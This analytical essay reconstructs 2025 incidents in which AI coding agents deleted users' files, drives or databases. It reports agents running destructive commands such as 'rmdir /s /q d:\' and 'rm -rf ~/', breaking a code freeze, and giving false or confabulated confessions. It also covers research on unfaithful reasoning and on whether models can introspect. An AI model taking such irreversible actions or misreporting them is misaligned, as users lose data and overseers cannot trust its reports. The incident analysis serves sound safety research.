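Google does not appear to have replied publicly to Gupta, though it could probably have answered some of this by running the same commands through the same version of its harness. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an AI-generated summary in a catalogue of AI incidents, states that Google issued urgent patches after reports of unauthorised code execution and lost data. The summary merges Gupta's loss with a security flaw that allowed data to be stolen silently, which might give the impression that Google responded to Gupta. A patch for that flaw would not stop an agent from misjudging where a folder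 is, and the summary doesn't identify any change that would.

### The false belief in each version

In all of these accounts, the agent was wrong about where the files were, but the accounts differ on when it made its mistake. In Gupta's version, the agent wrongly believed before the move that a folder existed, so it ran a command that destroyed files. In daxfohl's version, it mistook a deletion for a move.

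If the quotation marks were to blame, the agent believed the new folder was on the desktop when it was at the top of the drive. The move did no damage. The harm came from the agent's later belief that it had lost the data. If llm_nerd is right, the agent was correct about where things were until the files had arrived, and its only mistake was to search in the wrong folder.

In those last two versions, the agent destroyed nothing. Gupta's files still existed, but nobody knew where they were, and the agent's announcement gave him a reason to stop looking. Lemkin received a similar message from Replit's agent but tried the rollback anyway. Gupta had no rollback feature to try, and he said he didn't know the Windows command line well enough to doubt what he was reading.

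Gemini CLI therefore clearly misjudged the state of its environment, but whether it destroyed the files is doubtful. The case counts as one of the 2025 deletions based on Gupta's account, which may be mistaken.

### Would a read-after-write check have saved the files?

Gupta's remedy was a read-after-write check, in which the agent looks for the folder after trying to create it and before moving anything. Under his reconstruction, running `dir ..` to list the contents of the parent folder would have shown that `anuraag_xyz project` was missing, and the agent could have stopped with every file still in place. The folder would also have been missing from that listing if it was at the top of the drive.

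A check has to happen before the files overwrite one another, because afterward it can only reveal the loss. llm_nerd dismissed Gupta's related suggestion that the agent check whether a folder exists before creating it, because `mkdir` gives an error if the folder already exists. That is a fair point about `mkdir`, but it doesn't help with the `move` that followed, which depended on the folder being there.

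After the wildcard move, the agent checked only the folder the files had come from. A useful check has to cover the destination, but the agent said it couldn't see outside the project.

The agent's belief that it could see only the project may also have been false. Google's documentation describes a restriction on the folder in which a shell command starts, which the agent specifies relative to the project, but none on the paths inside the command. An agent that can run `move` on a folder one level up can presumably run `dir` on it too. clippyplz also remarked that the agent seemed willing to get around its tools while insisting that it could see only the project.

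Some harnesses let an agent write to a location it can't read, where a read-after-write check returns a refusal. The refusal doesn't show whether the folder exists. An agent that takes it to mean the folder is missing may report a loss that never happened, but skipping the check and assuming success would leave the agent in the same position as Gupta's. It is safer to avoid depending on such a location. The agent could have created the new folder inside the project, or asked Gupta to confirm that he could see it. It could also have copied the files and kept the originals until he had found the copies, which would have protected him under almost every account of what went wrong.

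A check can also succeed and still mislead, so it is more reliable when it doesn't reuse the name or method of the command it is checking. Suppose the quotation marks had sent the folder to the top of the drive, and the agent had then run `dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` to check for it. That command contains the same quotation marks, so it would have gone wrong in the same way and listed the misplaced folder, and the agent would have carried on. The only clue would have been the full path that `dir` prints above its listing. Plain `dir ..` has no quotation marks to garble and would have exposed the problem.

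The agent could also have built part of the check into the command by ending the destination with a backslash, as in `move 1 ..\1\`. A commenter called fireattack showed that Windows then requires the destination to be an existing folder. If there is none, the command reports that it cannot find the path and leaves the file alone instead of silently renaming it. Gupta's agent had already coped with a visible failure when it couldn't rename its own folder. But fireattack added that nobody can be sure a model will remember the backslash. The backslash also wouldn't help if the folder existed in the wrong place.

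daxfohl wanted protection that didn't rely on the agent's care. A sandbox alone would not have been enough, since the files disappeared from inside the project. In this commenter's view, the harness should be able to reverse any sequence of changes and return the user to the original state. Others in the thread asked why Gupta had no backup and wasn't using Git, the standard tool for saving earlier versions of code. An up-to-date copy outside the project would have restored his files whichever explanation is correct, without anyone having to work out where the originals had gone.

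## Which other deletions of 2025 came from the same kind of error?

It is doubtful whether the agent destroyed any of Gupta's files. The other losses of 2025 are mostly easier to believe, but the evidence does not show how a command meant for one folder came to cover a whole drive or home folder.

### The Antigravity deletion

Tassos M., a photographer and graphic designer from Greece, wanted a program that would sort his pictures into folders by the ratings he gave them. He told The Register that he was not a developer and knew only a little HTML, CSS and JavaScript. Google launched Antigravity on 18 November 2025, and nine days later its agent wiped his D: drive.

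According to Windows Central's *This is a critical failure on my part*, he was troubleshooting the program and asked the agent to delete the server's cache so he could restart the server. The right target was probably a folder of temporary files that a web-development tool can rebuild, such as `.vite`, the example given in How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone’s entire drive* (2025). The agent instead ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`.

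Without flags, `rmdir` removes only an empty folder. The `/s` flag makes it delete everything inside too, and `/q` suppresses the confirmation prompt that `/s` triggers. Both flags are normal for clearing a cache, and `/q` also keeps an agent's session from stalling. The deleted files bypassed the Recycle Bin because the command ran in a terminal, as *Google’s Antigravity AI wiped a full drive* (Verma, 2025) correctly explains. How-To Geek wrongly attributes this to `/q`.

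According to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*, Tassos had switched on Turbo mode, Antigravity's auto-run setting, so he had no chance to read this command before it ran. A commenter in a Hacker News thread started by tamnd pointed out that Turbo mode is not the default. Tassos accepted part of the blame but said that nothing during setup had suggested backing up the drive or isolating the agent. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* misleadingly describes the agent as "bypassing safeguards", although Tassos had turned off the confirmation step himself.

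Why the command had the wrong path is much less clear. The main evidence is the agent's reading of its log afterward. It told Tassos that the command appeared to have targeted the root of the drive instead of the project folder, which doesn't explain why the error happened. Verma mentions a quoting error and How-To Geek mentions a path parsing error, but both may be paraphrasing the agent.

remio, a software vendor, offers a fuller explanation on its blog. Suppose the cache was at `D:\AI Projects\MyAwesomeApp\.vite` and the agent left out the quotation marks. Windows would then split the path at the space. But the first piece would be `D:\AI`, so the command would have deleted a folder of that name, if there was one, and left the rest of the drive alone. To reach the root this way, the space would have to come straight after `D:\`, and hardly anyone starts a folder name with a space.

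Garbled quotation marks are a better candidate. In *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a user reported in 2026 that an agent was trying to delete one folder but, because of broken quoting, started deleting from the root of the D: drive. The mismatch between Node.js and Windows that may have misplaced Gupta's files could also cause this, if the garbled path left a lone backslash. This makes the theory plausible for Antigravity but doesn't confirm it.

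If the agent typed `d:\`, it wrote the wrong path, and rereading the command would have exposed the mistake. If it typed the full path and the quotation marks were mishandled as the command was passed to Windows, the command looked correct, and `d:\` is only the agent's later summary of what Windows did. The original tool call would show which happened. Tassos published an 11-minute video of his console and the agent's replies, but the press accounts quote only the short form of the command.

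The reports also differ on what survived. Windows Central reports that the drive's contents seem to be gone forever. How-To Geek reports that Recuva, a file-recovery program, couldn't salvage most of the media, while Verma writes that Recuva recovered files but none of them would open. According to The Register, Tassos had copies of most of the lost data on another drive. These reports are roughly compatible because the recovery failed but the copies limited the damage.

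Reports differ on whether the project folder survived. Notebookcheck's *Google AI deletes entire partition* says it was the only thing spared, but TechRadar lists the program's code among the losses. Verma reports that the agent tried to restore the project files itself after noticing that something was wrong. This might explain the difference, since a rebuilt folder could easily be mistaken for one that had survived.

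The agent's attempted repair may also have made the loss worse. Deleting a file normally just marks its space as free, so recovery software can often find the contents until something else is written there. Verma thinks the attempted repair probably overwrote some of the lost data. The safest response would have been to write nothing more to the drive.

Google told The Register that it was investigating. The AI Incident Database created its entry four months later, on 28 March 2026, and gives no outcome. The entry's two news reports are both based on Tassos's account, although The Register contacted him.

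### Tildes and empty variables

Claude Code's deletions involve a different problem with paths. On Linux and macOS, the shell replaces an initial tilde with the home folder's path before it runs a command, so when the command is `rm -rf ~/`, the deletion program receives only the full path, such as `/Users/maria/`. Quotation marks around the tilde prevent the replacement.

The shell also fills in variables, which are names that stand for stored text. A script might keep the location of its temporary files in a variable called `BUILD_DIR` and clear them with this command:

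`rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`

If the variable is unset, the shell normally substitutes empty text without reporting an error. The command becomes `rm -rf /*`, and the asterisk expands to every ordinary folder at the top of the file system. The command the agent wrote contains no obviously dangerous path, and its mistake is to assume that the variable has a value.

### The Ubuntu deletion

Mike Wolak filed issue 10077 in Claude Code's public bug tracker on 21 October 2025. The blog post *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions* describes the issue. Wolak was working on a firmware project in Ubuntu Linux, running inside Windows, when a deletion began at the root, `/`, the folder that contains all the others. The log filled with thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders such as `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc`, where ordinary users can't delete anything. Wolak's own files had no such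 protection, and he lost all of them.

The log recorded these messages but not the command that produced them. `rm -rf ~` doesn't fit the messages, because it would have emptied the home folder without touching `/bin`. Plain `rm -rf /` normally stops at once on Ubuntu, because `rm` won't delete the root unless the user adds an override. `rm -rf /*` gets around that protection, because `rm` receives the names of the individual folders, and it would produce errors like Wolak's. An empty variable could have produced that command, but the agent could also have typed it directly, so any claim that a variable expanded is an inference.

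Docker states as fact that the permission system failed to detect that the command would expand destructively before Wolak approved it. An empty variable would fit this account well, because an approval prompt shows a variable's name but not its contents. But Docker doesn't show the missing command, so its page is at best a lead for further research.

According to Docker, Wolak had left the permission system on, which would mean that auto-run mode was not to blame. Claude Code's restrictions did have gaps. In a Hacker News thread hosted by frontpage, a commenter called mjd wrote that the agent was supposed to be confined to one folder but would open files outside it if the path used a series of `..` steps. Anthropic had released a sandbox for Claude Code only the day before Wolak's report, according to gentic.news, and users had to switch it on themselves.

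Anthropic labelled the issue a bug and a security matter. There is no report that Wolak got his files back, and what the agent believed is unknown.

Later retellings have made the case look clearer than it is. Yurukusa's *Claude Code Deleted a User's Entire Home Directory* cites issue 10077 but describes a Mac user who asked for an old repository to be cleaned up, after which Claude Code ran `rm -rf ~/`. Those details come from a different deletion, in December. This version implies that a tilde caused Wolak's loss, which his error messages make unlikely.

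### A folder named with a tilde

The false belief is easiest to identify in issue 12637, which JeffreyUrban filed on 28 November. In an earlier session, Claude Code had accidentally created a folder named `~`. When the agent later tried to clean up, it deleted his home folder.

Docker and *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions* give different versions of the command. According to Docker, the agent ran `rm -rf ~` without quotation marks, which would have deleted the home folder. According to *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions*, it ran `rm -rf *` in the parent folder, and the shell expanded the asterisk to `~` and then the tilde to the home folder. The second explanation can't be right as it stands, because shells expand tildes before asterisks and don't expand tildes in the result. `rm -rf *` would have removed the stray folder and its neighbours but left the home folder alone. Tilde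 expansion is still well supported in this case, although the exact command is second-hand.

People make the same mistake. In *Becoming Homeless*, Hansen describes accidentally creating a folder named `~` at work and running `rm -r ~` to remove it, which deleted Hansen's home folder instead. The safe command is `rm -r ./~`, which removes the folder named `~` inside the current folder. Hansen had a weekly backup.

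The agent misjudged what the name `~` would mean in its next command. Listing the folder's contents would not have helped much, since it would only have confirmed that a folder called `~` existed. Running `ls ~` would have been more useful, because the shell would have expanded the tilde in the same way and listed the user's documents.

Neither account covers the permission settings. JeffreyUrban called the loss "super frustrating to recover from", so he was evidently recovering something, but it isn't clear how much he got back.

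### The Mac deletion

For Wolak's loss there are error messages without a command. For the Mac deletion that a Reddit user reported on 8 December, there is a command and not much else. *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac* reproduces the post. The user had asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository, and it ran:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

If the log is genuine, the shell expanded the tilde to the home folder, as it always does with an unquoted `~/` in that position. The loss included the desktop, the documents and the Keychain, where macOS stores passwords.

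The reason for the last item is unknown. Docker suggests that the agent may have thought the cleanup extended to the home folder, mistaken `~/` for a harmless separator, or reproduced a pattern from its training data. The repository may also have contained a stray folder called `~`, as JeffreyUrban's computer did. A listing that marks folders with a slash would then have shown `~/` next to the other three names, and the agent could have copied it. That would make the command a simple misreading, but the post doesn't mention such a folder.

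Docker's reconstruction includes a request to remove "unused test files, patches, and plan documents", which matches the first three folders in the command, but the post mentions only packages. Docker seems to have inferred the request from the command, so the quoted wording doesn't show what the user authorised.

Commenters in the Hacker News thread noted that Claude Code asks for approval before running `rm` by default. The user acknowledged working in "yolo mode" and wrote that they had used it for as long as such tools had offered it, and that this was their first problem with it. An approval prompt would have shown the `~/` before the command ran, but only a user who knew what it meant would have been alarmed.

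Some commenters doubted the story. One reader of the reposted version asked how Claude could have replied after deleting its own login credentials. The reply refers to "the Claude Code instance" in the third person, which suggests that the user had pasted the log into a separate conversation. That answers the objection, but the only public evidence is still one person's post. The poster asked whether the deletion could be reversed. Docker says it could not, because modern Macs soon clear deleted blocks on their solid-state drives.

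Cursor's deletions of June and August are similar but add little evidence about the cause. In another thread, *Evil Claude Cursor*, a Linux user running a late-June version of Cursor reported that the agent had deleted every file in a user folder but left the folder itself. The command `rm -rf ~` would do that on Linux, where an ordinary user can empty their home folder but usually can't remove it. Without knowing what command the agent ran or what the user had asked for, we can't tell whether the case meets the test for inclusion.

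### Amazon's Kiro agent

Accounts of these deletions often include a disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the cloud setup in which the system ran, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees told the newspaper that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer operating it and that the engineers had not required the usual approval from a second person.

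Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the disruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about it. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

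This explains how Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why deletion seemed like a good solution. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that the new safeguards are hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of user error. That objection is weak, since peer review also catches human mistakes. A stronger one is that user error doesn't rule out agent error, because an engineer can give an agent too much access and the agent can then use it badly.

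The sides also disagree about a second disruption, which employees linked to another Amazon tool. Amazon first told the Financial Times that this incident hadn't affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false.

The Kiro case doesn't meet the test for inclusion because nobody has reported lost data or identified a false belief. Kiro may have judged the environment correctly and accepted a long interruption in order to rebuild it cleanly. The case would come much closer to qualifying if Kiro mistook the live system for a test copy, but nothing in the published accounts suggests this. Amazon's internal postmortem might resolve the question.

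A deletion from 2026 has the elements missing here. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, used Claude Code to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop caused confusion over which system was real and which parts were safe to delete. Instead of removing duplicates, the agent destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course material. Grigorev restored the data with help from AWS support.

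### What self-reported cases can establish

One well-documented deletion shows that a failure is possible, and several can reveal a shared mechanism. We can't tell from these cases how often the failure happens, because people don't report uneventful sessions. For example, we know that the Mac user had run Claude Code in yolo mode for a long time without trouble only because it eventually deleted the home folder.

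In one of the few available counts, Yurukusa reports two losses of this general kind, a deleted backup folder and an article overwritten with a draft, in a log of 3,529 entries from running Claude Code autonomously. This is not a reliable failure rate for agents in general because the log covers one user's work, its entries are not complete sessions, and Yurukusa sells a kit for preventing such accidents.

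*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) repeatedly tested OpenAI's Codex CLI, running GPT-5.6-sol, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten reconstructed incidents without approval prompts. One incident involved the loss of iCloud documents, and both products repeated that loss in every session. Across the other nine incidents, including one in which an agent deleted and recreated an environment, each product completed 27 sessions without doing harm.

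That is encouraging, but each product had only three attempts at each incident. An agent that caused harm half the time would still avoid harm in all three attempts one time in eight. The models are also newer than the ones that deleted files in 2025, so the results don't show how likely the original accidents were.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) found data loss in 31.1% of the GitHub issues it analysed. Those issues were all reports of failures, so the percentage does not show how often sessions in general lose data.

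The reports are also a skewed sample of the losses. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI caused it, keep a record, and get that record to a person who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as in scope. As a hypothetical example, if half the incidents that reached each filter passed it, only one in 64 would reach the database.

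Dramatic losses pass these filters more easily. A photographer notices an empty drive immediately, and an apology from the agent makes newspapers more likely to cover the story. A developer may not notice for weeks that an agent has replaced a settings file with blank values, a case that *Claude Code dangerously-skip-permissions* also mentions. Six of the eight 2025 cases involve a wiped home folder, drive or computer, but in the larger collection by Zhong and colleagues, only 14% of the reports of harm involved a user's personal files outside the project. That collection also depends on people reporting what happened, so the proportion among all losses could be even lower.

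Media coverage also distorts the record of these incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, so a lesser-known agent's absence from the 2025 cases is not evidence that it is safer. The number of articles about a case also doesn't measure how serious it was. The AI Incident Database links five reports to the Kiro disruption, including *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), but only two to the Antigravity deletion. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cautions that incident data usually reflect how people report incidents more than how often incidents occur.

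Better logs would help establish why each deletion happened, though not how often deletions happen. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases mostly hold high-level descriptions, and that outsiders can't analyse companies' internal records. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a draft of the accompanying code of practice asked for the chain of events and the relevant model outputs. Those reports go to the authorities, though, and one person's wiped drive may not count as a serious incident.

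Users often can't determine for themselves what the agent was doing. Claude Code keeps its session records in the `.claude` folder inside the home folder, so a command that deletes the home folder can delete those records too.

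## How can anyone know what an agent believed?

Most published explanations of the 2025 deletions come from the agents themselves. Replit's agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware, and rated the severity of its behaviour 95 out of 100. Gemini CLI wrote that a review of its commands confirmed its "gross incompetence". Antigravity apologised to Tassos for a "critical failure on my part", a phrase Windows Central used as a headline.

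The agents' replies read like confessions. They mix claims that could be checked against a log, such as which command ran, with claims about states of mind, which no log records.

### Questions that invite a confession

Lemkin asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" He had already named the deletion, the missing permission and the freeze, so the agent only had to agree and add detail. The Register reports that the agent gave the severity score because Lemkin asked for one. When Tassos asked whether he had ever given permission to delete all the files on his D: drive, Antigravity began by assuring him that he hadn't.

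Lemkin had also made the agent write an apology email the day before he discovered the deletion. In the blog post *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke argues that this kind of pressure backfires because a model's earlier messages strongly influence its next one. A model that has written as an incompetent assistant is therefore likely to keep doing so. Goedecke offers no experimental evidence, and partly guesses from Lemkin's posts how hard Lemkin pressed the agent.

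Gemini CLI fits this pattern less well. Slashdot reported that it confessed after several failed searches for the files, and the reports don't mention Gupta asking it an accusing question.

A model asked to explain an action may defend it even when it was wrong. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) had three models explain another system's actions in 20 cases where the action was demonstrably wrong. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each defended the wrong action in 16 cases, and Gemini did so in 19. The models cited correct figures but used them to justify the action instead of questioning it. The sample is small, but it suggests that whether an agent expresses remorse may depend more on how the user asks than on what the agent did.

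Journalists can also report an agent's account as fact. On 23 July, Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost. Lemkin had posted days earlier that the rollback had worked. Hackaday's version matches the agent's false statement and probably came from it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

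An agent's commands are the strongest evidence of what it believed. An agent that runs `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"` to put files in a folder is acting as though the folder exists, whatever it writes about the command later. But one command can fit several beliefs. An agent could run `rmdir /s /q d:\` because it had the wrong path for the cache, or because it had the right path and left most of it out. Garbled quotation marks could also have produced that command, so an investigator needs both the command the model wrote and the one that reached the operating system.

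The output that the model received shows what information it had. Gemini CLI overlooked an error if `mkdir` returned one, but if `mkdir` reported success, it was reasonable to conclude that the folder existed. The output doesn't show how the model interpreted it, but experiments can test this. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) uses controlled questions and varied inputs instead of asking a model to explain itself. For Replit, an investigator could show the same model the empty query result and ask whether the whole database was empty, then change the query's filter and ask again. This would show how the model tends to interpret such results, but not how it interpreted this one in July.

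Reasoning the agent wrote before acting ranks third, although it is the only evidence in which the agent might state its belief outright, for example "the table is empty, so a push is safe". Neither the outcome nor an angry user can have influenced it. Gupta's published exchange includes a little of this reasoning, such as the agent's remark that it couldn't rename the folder it was in. The press accounts of the Replit and Antigravity deletions quote none.

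After-the-fact accounts rank last as evidence of what an agent believed. They can point an investigator to a line in the log, but they can't establish a belief without that line. In tamnd's Hacker News thread about Antigravity, a commenter called eviks complained that the user had posted a long conversation with the AI but not the sequence of commands that led to the loss.

### Does written reasoning match what drives the action?

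Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. A common way to test whether this reasoning shows how the model reached its answer is to plant a hint in the question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, the reasoning should mention the hint.

*Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 open-weight models. They acknowledged the hint's influence in 79.4% of cases for one kind of rule-breaking hint, but in only 35.5% when the hint appealed to consistency with a prior answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the model's thinking but not in its answer, and in another 11.8% it appeared in neither. Records of the visible answers alone would therefore have omitted the hint in about two thirds of these cases.

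These rates probably don't apply directly to deletions. Training may discourage a model from disclosing that it followed a hint, but it is harder to see why it would discourage a model from mentioning that a table looks empty.

A model may also settle on an answer before its written reasoning shows it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes, small programs trained to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity, with a second model that saw only the written reasoning. On a test that mostly requires recall, the probes could identify the answer much earlier than the second model. The gap was smaller on graduate-level science questions. It fell from 0.417 to 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.435 to 0.227 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, on a measure where zero means that both methods improve at the same rate.

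Clearing a cache is routine, so it may resemble the recall questions more than the hard ones, and an agent could have chosen its command before writing any justification for it. This extrapolates from multiple-choice tests, but it is a reason to trust the command over the reasoning where they conflict. A conflict can also help locate the mistake. If Antigravity's reasoning named the cache folder and its next tool call named `d:\`, the agent probably made the mistake when it wrote the path, rather than by confusing the drive with the cache.

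### Role-play or a second look at the log?

In the Hacker News thread about Gupta's loss, a commenter called chowells wondered why anyone would ask one of these tools to explain itself. The commenter thought the tools could not reflect on their own thinking and could only role-play how a human might answer.

Another commenter, gpm, agreed about metacognition but pointed out that the model can reread the session, because the harness usually sends the same text again with the follow-up question. Some products let the model see more of that text than the user can. gpm expected the model to read the log faster than a person would, but no better, and treated an interesting answer as a reason to check the log personally. nullc replied that the model would still make up something plausible, and suggested testing this by inventing a session and asking the model why it had done those things. nullc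 said it would give reasons for actions it had never taken.

The Replit case offers evidence for both sides. The agent named `npm run db:push` and quoted the standing rule it had broken. It could have found both by rereading the log, but not the panic or the score of 95 that it also reported. Its false claim to have destroyed months of work is also something a person might say after such an accident. If Lemkin had already switched from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet could have read the log but would have had no internal state from the deletion to report.

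Rereading the log was less useful in the Gemini CLI case. When the agent wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently", it was guessing at a result it should have been able to look up, unless the harness had left that result out of the log. (gpm had seen tools that didn't show the model whether a command had failed, or that cut the command's output until it was useless.) The agent did identify `mkdir` as the command to investigate, and Gupta's AI-assisted reconstruction starts from the same suspicion.

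That suspicion may well have been wrong. If the files went to the top of the drive, `mkdir` and the moves all worked, and the agent confessed to a failure that never happened. We tend to believe people who incriminate themselves because they have something to lose, but a model loses nothing by apologising to a user, so its account is no more credible for being a confession.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that helps explain why rereading can fail. The researchers planted a false statement in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. They then presented the same statement, word for word, labeled as a user message, a tool output or a memory block entry. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels made the model significantly more likely to reject the statement explicitly, with gains of 23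 to 93 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models behind Lemkin's agent, rejected the statement 53.3% of the time when it appeared in the model's own reasoning and 93.3% when it came from the user.

This suggests pasting the log into a new conversation instead of asking the agent to review its own work, as the Mac user seems to have done in December. The evidence is limited to arithmetic and logic problems, with 30 trials per combination. The researchers counted only explicit rejections, although the models often reached the right answer without mentioning the error.

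Developers can also train models to report their mistakes. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that wrote a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. OpenAI rewarded the report only for honesty, and admitting a violation never reduced the reward for the main answer. The model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases, averaged across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

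Most of these misses happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. The second cause limits the method's value here, because an agent acting on a false belief usually doesn't know the belief is false. Lemkin might have learned from such a report that the agent had broken the freeze, but not that it had misread the query.

### Can a model report its own internal state?

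chowells and gpm both took it for granted that models have no metacognition. Research since then suggests a more complicated answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capitals, and added it to a model's processing during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. They often did so before writing anything that could have given it away.

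Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles nullc's invented session. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, where it made no sense, and then asked the model about it. The model called the word an accident, so it doesn't claim to have intended every word in its replies. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier processing, it accepted the word as intentional, a report that was false even though it depended on the model's internal state.

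*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a setup closer to questioning an agent after a deletion. The researchers injected a concept during the first turn of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked about the concept in the second. The visible text was the same with and without the injection. When they simply asked, the injection raised the share of "yes" answers from a 32-billion-parameter model only from 0.2% to 0.3%, although the model's internal activity still carried information about the concept. With other prompts, its answers reflected more of this information.

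Researchers disagree about how much such results prove. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a report counts as introspection only if it draws on internal states beyond what the input reveals, and that tests based on classifying self-reports don't establish this. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) kept the visible text fixed, changed the hidden states and found that the reports changed with them. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and cites experiments from 1977 in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were not the actual causes.

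The most relevant result for "panicked" and "horrified" comes from *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), in which researchers gave models an internal state that represented pain and changed their behaviour. They could train a model to name the state without error. Without that training, the models reported it no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. Replit's agent could therefore have been in some state that made its choices worse without being able to report it, or it could have written "panicked" with no such state, and the word doesn't help us decide which.

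None of these experiments involved asking a model why it ran a command. Detecting an injected concept one time in five does not show that a model can correctly report how it interpreted a query result.

### The minimum record

To settle what an agent believed, somebody has to keep the following:

- the full text sent to the model before the destructive command, including standing instructions and anything the harness had shortened
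- the tool call as the model wrote it and the command as the operating system received it
- the complete output and exit status of each earlier command, as returned to the model
- any reasoning the model wrote before the command, including reasoning hidden from the user
- the versions of the model and harness, and the permission settings
- a snapshot of the files or database from just before the command
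- the user's later questions, if anyone quotes the agent's answers

Logs have to be stored where the agent can't delete them. The original commands and their output would probably be enough to show what the agents believed in the Gemini CLI and Antigravity cases. They wouldn't be enough in Lemkin's case, because a log could show that a query came back empty without showing that this was why the agent ran `db:push`.

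Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a finished transcript can't show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They propose restoring the situation just before the action, changing one thing in the history the agent sees, and letting the agent continue. In Lemkin's case, an investigator could replace the empty query result with the true number of records. The false belief was probably a cause if the agent then ran `db:push` much less often, but not if it ran the command just as often. To test whether the agent had lost track of the freeze instruction, the investigator could repeat that instruction just before the command.

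*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) offers a way to choose what to change by identifying the parts of a session that sharply increased the likelihood of the agent's action.

Restoring the situation is harder than copying the files. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored identical snapshots of 24 test situations in which tools sometimes failed at random. When the failure rate was 5%, 9 of the 24 continued differently from the original run, and at 20%, 20 did. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence, and restoring it removed every difference. Even before that fix, the restored copies agreed with one another, so comparing them only with each other would have missed the problem.

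Exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on a company's servers. The investigator would then have to run each version many times and compare how often the deletion occurs. This also requires access to the same model, so the full record is less useful once the company retires that model.

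## How does a false belief about the environment lead to a destructive command?

An agent with a false belief can destroy data without making any further mistake. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how such errors develop in 1,184 failed runs on a benchmark of terminal tasks. The study tested seven models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, one of the two models Lemkin used.

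In each run they looked for the error that determined the eventual failure. The most common was a false premise, at 30.7%, meaning that the agent acted on an assumption it hadn't verified. Misread output accounted for only 4.4%, but the two categories are hard to separate, because one of their examples of a false premise begins with a misunderstood error message.

The median decisive error came at step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16. These runs ended in unfinished tasks, so the percentages don't apply to deletions. But the delay probably matters for deletions too, because in that time an agent can run several more commands, possibly including `rm`, based on the same false belief.

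### What the belief is about

Zhao and colleagues sort errors mainly by how they arise. Sorting them by what the agent is wrong about is more useful for choosing a check, because a command that exposes one kind of error can miss another. An agent can be wrong about which object a name or path refers to, whether the last command worked, how much a command will affect, what it is currently allowed to do, and whether a loss can be undone.

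Mistakes about names and paths are a common cause of reported losses. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* sorts by cause 72 incidents that harmed real users, and the largest group, with 23, is "wrong target." This group includes wrong recipients and wrong amounts of money as well as wrong folders and databases.

The same researchers rebuilt the Replit deletion as an experiment. A model had to repair a broken search in a demo application whose tests recreated the table of executives each time they ran. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions when the tests used the production database, but in none of the 15 sessions when the tests used a temporary one. This supports Lemkin's view that the shared database was the biggest issue. It doesn't confirm the agent's account, because the models in the experiment destroyed the records by running tests, while Lemkin's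 agent reported running `db:push` after an empty query.

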